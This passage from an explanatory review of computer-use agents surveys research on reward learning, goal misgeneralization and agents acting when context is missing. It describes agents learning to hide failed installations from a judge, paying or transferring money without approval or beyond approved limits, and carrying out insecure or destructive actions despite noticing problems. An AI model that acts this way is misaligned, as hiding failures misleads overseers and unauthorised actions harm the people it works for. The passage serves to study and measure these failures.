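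In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI can act or defer to a person who can switch it off. The AI has no incentive to defer if it has all of the person's information, and always has one if the person has all of the AI's information. Between these extremes, though, making the person better informed or the AI less informed sometimes gives the AI reason to defer less.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

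Developers can also learn a reward function by asking people to judge attempts at a task. The judge sees two attempts, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and picks the better one. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of an attempt, the usual model is

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau_B))}{\exp(r(\tau_A)) + \exp(r(\tau_B))}$$

Training finds the reward function that best predicts the judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise it.

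In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. For each task, they used more than 52,000 comparisons, which a program judged using a known true reward. The learned reward model had all the information it needed.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
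|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because speed had correlated slightly with reward in the training data. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, even when the distance was negative because the spoon was behind the person's head. These failures also scored higher under the learned rewards than the behaviour of successful robots, so poor reinforcement learning wasn't the cause.

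This is causal confusion in a reward function instead of a policy, and it can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of collecting it.

The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reveal the problem. When Tien and colleagues added some kinds of noise to the judgements, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Maximising a learned reward takes the agent into situations that the comparisons didn't cover. The researchers tried penalising the agent for moving too far from the training data, but performance fell further.

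One of their experiments closely resembles the clerk's situation. The judge's preferences depended on what happened to the food on the spoon, but the reward model's input didn't include the food. A robot trained with this reward model brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. When the input included the food, the success rate was 97%.

A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not see the food. The missing information was therefore needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The clerk's agent, by contrast, needs the managers' decisions for both.

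### When the judge sees less than the agent

In the cases so far, the person has known more than the learner. When an agent does the work, it can know more than the person who rates it, since it may open dozens of files and windows while that person sees only a short summary.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what an agent learns from such ratings. Suppose the true course of events is $\vec s$, which produces the observations $\vec o$. The judge doesn't know $\vec s$ and has a belief $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$ about what might have happened. If $G$ is the true total reward, the judge's estimate is

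$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)\,G(\vec s')$$

Standard training treats the judge's preferences as if they were about what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, this training favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, so it rewards work that looks good to the judge.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average reward as estimated by the judge. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates it and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. By definition,

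$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose no policy both looks best to the judge and is truly best. The policy that looks best then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so it must make the judge overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real reward to make a better impression. Neither requires the agent to intend to deceive.

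In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one costs 5. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, and a failure hidden this way costs 6. The judge sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried. If half of all attempts succeed, the values are:

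| What the agent does | True value | Value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the judge's suspicion on seeing a log without CUDA exceeds 83%, and the simulations switched at this predicted point. But suspicion can also do harm, as in another example where a successful installation normally leaves no message. A judge who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the work can push it to produce a long log that nobody wants.

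An office agent could learn the same habits. Suppose a manager rates its work from a daily list of payments, and the agent can either list a failed payment or leave it out. If she assumes that any invoice missing from the list hasn't arrived yet, her ratings will favour leaving failures out.

### Modelling what the judge believed

If a developer knows what the judge believes on seeing each log, training can account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their two examples. The standard method never chose the best policy, while the adjusted method chose it in three of the four versions, although they attribute one of those successes to luck.

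In the remaining case, the judge's feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the reward. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only the average value of those two outcomes from the judge's preferences. A reward function that gives a very large bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed would fit the feedback. An agent trained on it would hide errors even though the developer had modelled the judge correctly.

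In general, the feedback can't rule out a change to the reward that leaves the judge's estimate the same for every possible log. Lang and colleagues prove that if adding a constant is the only such change, small errors in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. If there are other such changes, a better model of the judge won't rule them out.

Their mathematics assumes that the judge has a probability for every complete course of events, but nobody thinks about a day's computer work that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe the judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an earlier experiment they cite, people watching a video gave good ratings to a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front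 of the ball. If the developer knows that the judges believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

Lang and Forré show that a developer can use a broader model of the judge's beliefs instead of an exact one, provided that it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the exact model could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

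Showing the judge more may be simpler than modelling what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy ratings based on partial information with a few that take more work and are based on everything that happened. In the office, the manager could rate most days from the payment list and check a few against the bank's records, which would also show failed payments.

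## What finished computer-use agents do when context is missing

The methods described so far all shape an agent during training. A company that buys a finished agent usually has neither the recordings nor the rewards the developer used, so it can only give the agent tasks and observe what it does.

Suppose the clerk's company buys an agent that another firm trained on recordings like hers. The agent may have learned the usual habit of paying. It may be pursuing a visible stand-in for approval, such as the assistant's green label. Or it may represent both the clerk's goal and the fact that it hasn't heard from the manager.

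The company could compare these explanations using three kinds of screen. The first shows no sign of the manager's decision. The second shows the green label and a message in which the manager approves the payment. The third also shows the label, but with a message in which the manager refuses the payment.

| What the agent learned | No sign of approval | Label and approval | Label but refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
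| The habit of paying | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| To pay labelled invoices | Holds | Pays | Pays |
| The clerk's intent, and what it doesn't know | Asks, or holds until it hears | Pays | Holds |

The table assumes that the agent always takes its likeliest action instead of sampling.

An agent that holds an unlabelled invoice may be careful, or it may only be checking that a label is present. The refused invoice separates these explanations, because an agent that checks only for a label would process it. The approved invoice tests whether the agent asks about everything, even when it has approval.

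An agent that makes a payment without approval may have noticed that context was missing and paid anyway because training rewarded it for finishing. Good behaviour can also be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because that serves the goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

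Langosco, Koch and colleagues examined the failure in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During training, the coin was always on the right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past obstacles and monsters skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward was correct and there was no demonstrator, so the problem can arise without a faulty reward or hidden context. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

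Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar fault in a language model later that year. Their prompt included example sums with unknown variables, in which the model had to ask for the missing values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" An agent can therefore learn to ask questions out of habit, whether or not any information is missing.

Tien and colleagues showed with robots that learned rewards can have the same problem. No one appears to have published an equivalent experiment for office work, which would train a computer-use agent on tasks where two goals coincide and then test it where they differ. Researchers have, however, tested how finished agents act when information is missing or contradictory.

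### Blind goal-directedness

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks that run on OSWorld. It measures "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. There are 30 tasks of each kind, and the rates below are averages over nine models:

| Kind of task | Example | Agent set out to do the undesired thing | Agent fully did it |
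|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | Post the contents of a file, which turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing or ambiguous details | Run "a script" to tidy a folder that contains two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Protect private files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

The tasks with missing details most closely resemble the clerk's case. In the script task, agents often chose by file name without reading the contents, and all the files were lost. In other tasks, they made up email addresses or transfer amounts.

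The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and some small open models. Another language model, o4-mini, judged each run from the agent's reasoning, its actions and a text description of the screen. It agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. Its errors about intentions in that sample were all false positives, so the reported rates of those intentions may be slightly too high.

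Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate of undesired intentions, at 63.3%. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 84.4% but did less damage, mainly because it was less capable and fully carried out its intentions in only 21.1% of tasks.

These figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models are also more than a year old.

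The researchers then tried two additions to the agents' instructions. One told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. The other also told it to pause and reflect before each step. Undesired intentions fell most for GPT-4.1, from 84.4% to 44.4%, and Claude Opus 4, from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less.

A few sentences of instruction can't give a model much new ability, so these two models must already have been able to notice many of the problems. Some of the agents' written reasoning supports this. In the file-protection task, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then used the insecure one anyway. But the added instructions also hinted at what might be wrong. Since every task contained a problem, the results don't show how often the instructions would stop an agent from doing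 legitimate work.

### Whether newer agents ask

*AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes five ways an agent can respond when it lacks a fact: ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on but state its assumptions, carry on as if its assumptions were facts, or leave out the affected part without saying so. If the agent states an assumption only after making an irreversible payment, the user can no longer stop the payment.

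The newest models do ask about missing context, but not often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who left out some of their requirements. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

Many of the questions were also unhelpful. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. The agents did ask more often when told to check. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

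Timing matters as well, because a question about an invoice is of little use if the agent has already paid it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three slightly older models 100 sessions each on incomplete workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

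### Right answers without the missing fact

An agent that guesses well can appear to understand a request. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that received video from a wearer's point of view and a request from the wearer, such as to buy a product like one in view. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one object, and a single question would have settled which one the wearer meant.

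None of the six models asked a question in more than one of the 28 tasks with live video, or in more than two when given the whole video in advance. GPT-6.1 Terra still reached the right result in 23 of the 28 live tasks. A review of 78 successful live runs by four models found that in 69, the agent chose while at least two objects were still plausible and called for different choices. The agent received an answer to a question before choosing in only three runs.

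The clerk's agent would have the same kind of luck with every invoice that the manager happened to approve.

A stricter score would depend on what the agent saw before it acted. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) scores web agents on whether the answer looks right, whether the agent saw the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supports the answer. In one example, an agent confidently reported what the health website WebMD had published about burnout, although it had seen only a page of loosely related search results. Under this kind of scoring, a payment by the clerk's agent would count as a success only if the agent had seen the approval before clicking Pay.

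### A missing rule leaves no gap

Agents are more likely to notice some kinds of missing information than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different information from 48 tasks but still scored the agents against the complete version. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). The agents called tools instead of working through a screen.

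| What the instructions left out | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs and other working details | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions and approval rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents rarely finished when they weren't given the goal. Without the rules, they finished as often as before but almost always broke at least one. These violations don't show disobedience, because nobody had told the agents the rules. The clerk's agent is in the same position if its recordings and instructions never mention the manager.

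Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when given complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Agents seldom asked about rules, probably because they could finish the task without knowing them.

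In an example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), an agent was filling in a feedback form with a required question about how a colleague could improve. The user hadn't supplied an answer, so the agent asked for one instead of inventing it. This gap was easier to notice than an unrecorded phone call would be, because the empty required field was visible on the screen.

Agents may not be more careful when a mistake could do more damage, either. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave command-line agents 2,208 variants of instructions for maintaining software. They varied how clear the action and its target were, and whether a mistake would affect a shared live system. Across five combinations of model and agent software, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They were only slightly less likely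 to act when there were signs of greater potential damage. The agents ran with confirmation requests switched off, which may have encouraged them to proceed.

Asking the user for missing details helps when a developer builds that ability into the agent. In *MemU-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B-A17B completed 13.6% of tasks that omitted necessary details, such as the time for an alarm, and 39.0% when it could ask the user for a rough clue.

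### When the evidence contradicts the action

*Bank-World* (2026) is the closest published match to the clerk's job. Its agents must get approval through a review queue before taking certain financial actions. Gemini took twelve actions without approval, Opus took eleven and Sol took eight. Gemini also exceeded the approved amount five times. In one case, it read that a revised request was still pending and then transferred \$51,800, although the approved limit was \$43,650, while in another attempt at the same task it waited.

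The agent had the relevant information on that occasion and acted against it, so an unauthorised payment is not good evidence that an agent's training data left out approvals.

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested single decisions in which the right response was to stop, such as when the instruction was to click a red button but every button on the screen was blue. GPT-5 chose the right action on 76.2% of ordinary instructions but stopped on only 1.1% of those that the screen contradicted. Prompting it to check feasibility before acting raised the stopping rate to 48.4% and left its accuracy on ordinary instructions unchanged.

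The researchers also compared the internal activity of some open models on ordinary instructions and on instructions that the screen contradicted, and found a pattern that distinguished the two. They built a system that used this pattern to detect contradictions and adjusted the model's activity to make stopping more likely. Together with the prompt, the system raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success on contradicted instructions from 7.4% to 71.4%, while its success on ordinary instructions fell by only one percentage point.

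This suggests that the model had represented something about the contradiction without acting on it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because language models wrote the contradictory instructions by altering the ordinary ones, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in wording. It also covers only contradictions the model could see. A representation of "I haven't heard from the manager" would be harder to find, because the screen would look the same whether or not the manager had approved.

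### Teaching an agent to find out

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move* (not the VideoAgentTrek team), trained agents to discover hidden properties of an interface by acting and watching the result. In one task, the agent has to drag an object to a matching outline, but the object moves by a hidden multiple $g$ of the mouse movement:

$$\text{object movement} = g \times \text{mouse movement}$$

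The value of $g$ changes from one attempt to the next, and the first screenshot doesn't show it, so the agent has to experiment. If moving the mouse 100 pixels shifts the object by 50, the agent can infer that $g$ is 0.5 and that it needs to move the mouse 400 pixels to shift the object the remaining 200.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the ordinary version of the task but only 2.0% of the time when $g$ was hidden. A model with 9 billion parameters learned from 24,000 demonstrations of six tasks, in which scripts moved the mouse, observed the effect and adjusted. This small model succeeded in 41.3% of the hidden-multiple tasks after this training and 92.0% after further reinforcement learning. Its movements also came closer to the size that $g$ required. The small model had practised these tasks and Astra hadn't, so the comparison shows the effect of training rather than which model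 is better in general.

Another task comes unusually close to testing the effect of a demonstrator's hidden knowledge. Ten identical-looking options each hide a different message, which appears only when the cursor is over that option. The agent has to click the option with a particular message. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator searched until they found it. In a second set, the demonstrator always moved straight to the right option and clicked, as someone who already knew the answer would.

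Agents trained on the searching demonstrations succeeded 99.3% of the time, and those trained on the direct ones 40.7%. Choosing at random would succeed 10% of the time. In 46 of the second group's 61 successes, the agent moved more than once, although no demonstration of that task showed more than one movement. Demonstrations that skipped the search therefore made the agent much worse but didn't remove its ability to search.

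An agent can hover over an option without risk and see the message at once. It can't learn a manager's decision by moving the mouse, and a wrong click on Pay may be permanent. The small model did much worse on two tasks that required rotating part of an image into place and counted only the first release of the mouse. Even after reinforcement learning, it succeeded 27.3% of the time on one and 11.3% on the other.

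Agents can also learn to judge whether earlier recordings still apply. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 apps and finds that only 44% still took the same steps. The researchers deliberately altered some suggested routes and trained agents to decide whether to follow each route, use part of it or ignore it. The trained agents rejected more of the wrong routes and still used correct ones. The researchers could label the training examples because they had made the alterations themselves, but nobody could label the clerk's recordings this way without knowing about her calls.

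### Tracing a failure to the recordings

None of these results shows that hidden context in demonstrations caused a finished agent to fail. Developers rarely disclose their demonstration data, and they also train agents with reinforcement learning, which can reward finishing a task whether or not anyone approved it. Agents also fail for simpler reasons. When Choi and colleagues labelled the failures of GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, many had several causes. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent had missed an operation that wasn't directly visible, such as a command in a menu. The clerk's agent might pay a refused invoice because it never opened the menu that contained the approval field.

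A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would record clerks processing 1,000 invoices with the manager's decision shown in a panel on the screen. The decisions would be unrelated to anything else on the invoice. The researchers would then make three versions of the recordings:

1. The original, with the panel visible.
2. A copy with the panel blacked out.
3. A blacked-out copy with a green label added to the images, matching the manager's decision 94% of the time.

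The clerks' clicks would be identical in all three versions, so any consistent difference between the resulting agents would come from what the recordings showed. The researchers would add the label afterwards, so the clerks couldn't have used it. The researchers would train several agents on each version, all starting from the same model, to allow for chance differences between training runs.

The researchers would then test every agent, and the starting model, on the three kinds of invoice screen described earlier. The manager's decision would arrive by message, which happened in none of the recordings, and the agents could ask a manager questions. If the agents trained with the panel blacked out paid more invoices without approval than those trained with it visible, hidden context would be the likely cause. If the agents trained with the label put unlabelled invoices on hold but paid labelled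 ones that the manager had refused, they would have learned to treat the label as approval. If the starting model already paid every invoice and training on any version of the recordings didn't change that, the cause would lie in its earlier training.

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, the researchers could train copies of each agent further with one of two rewards. One would count any completed payment as a success, and the other would check the payment against the manager's decision. The experiment needn't be very expensive, since a few hundred recordings were enough to train PC Agent-E.
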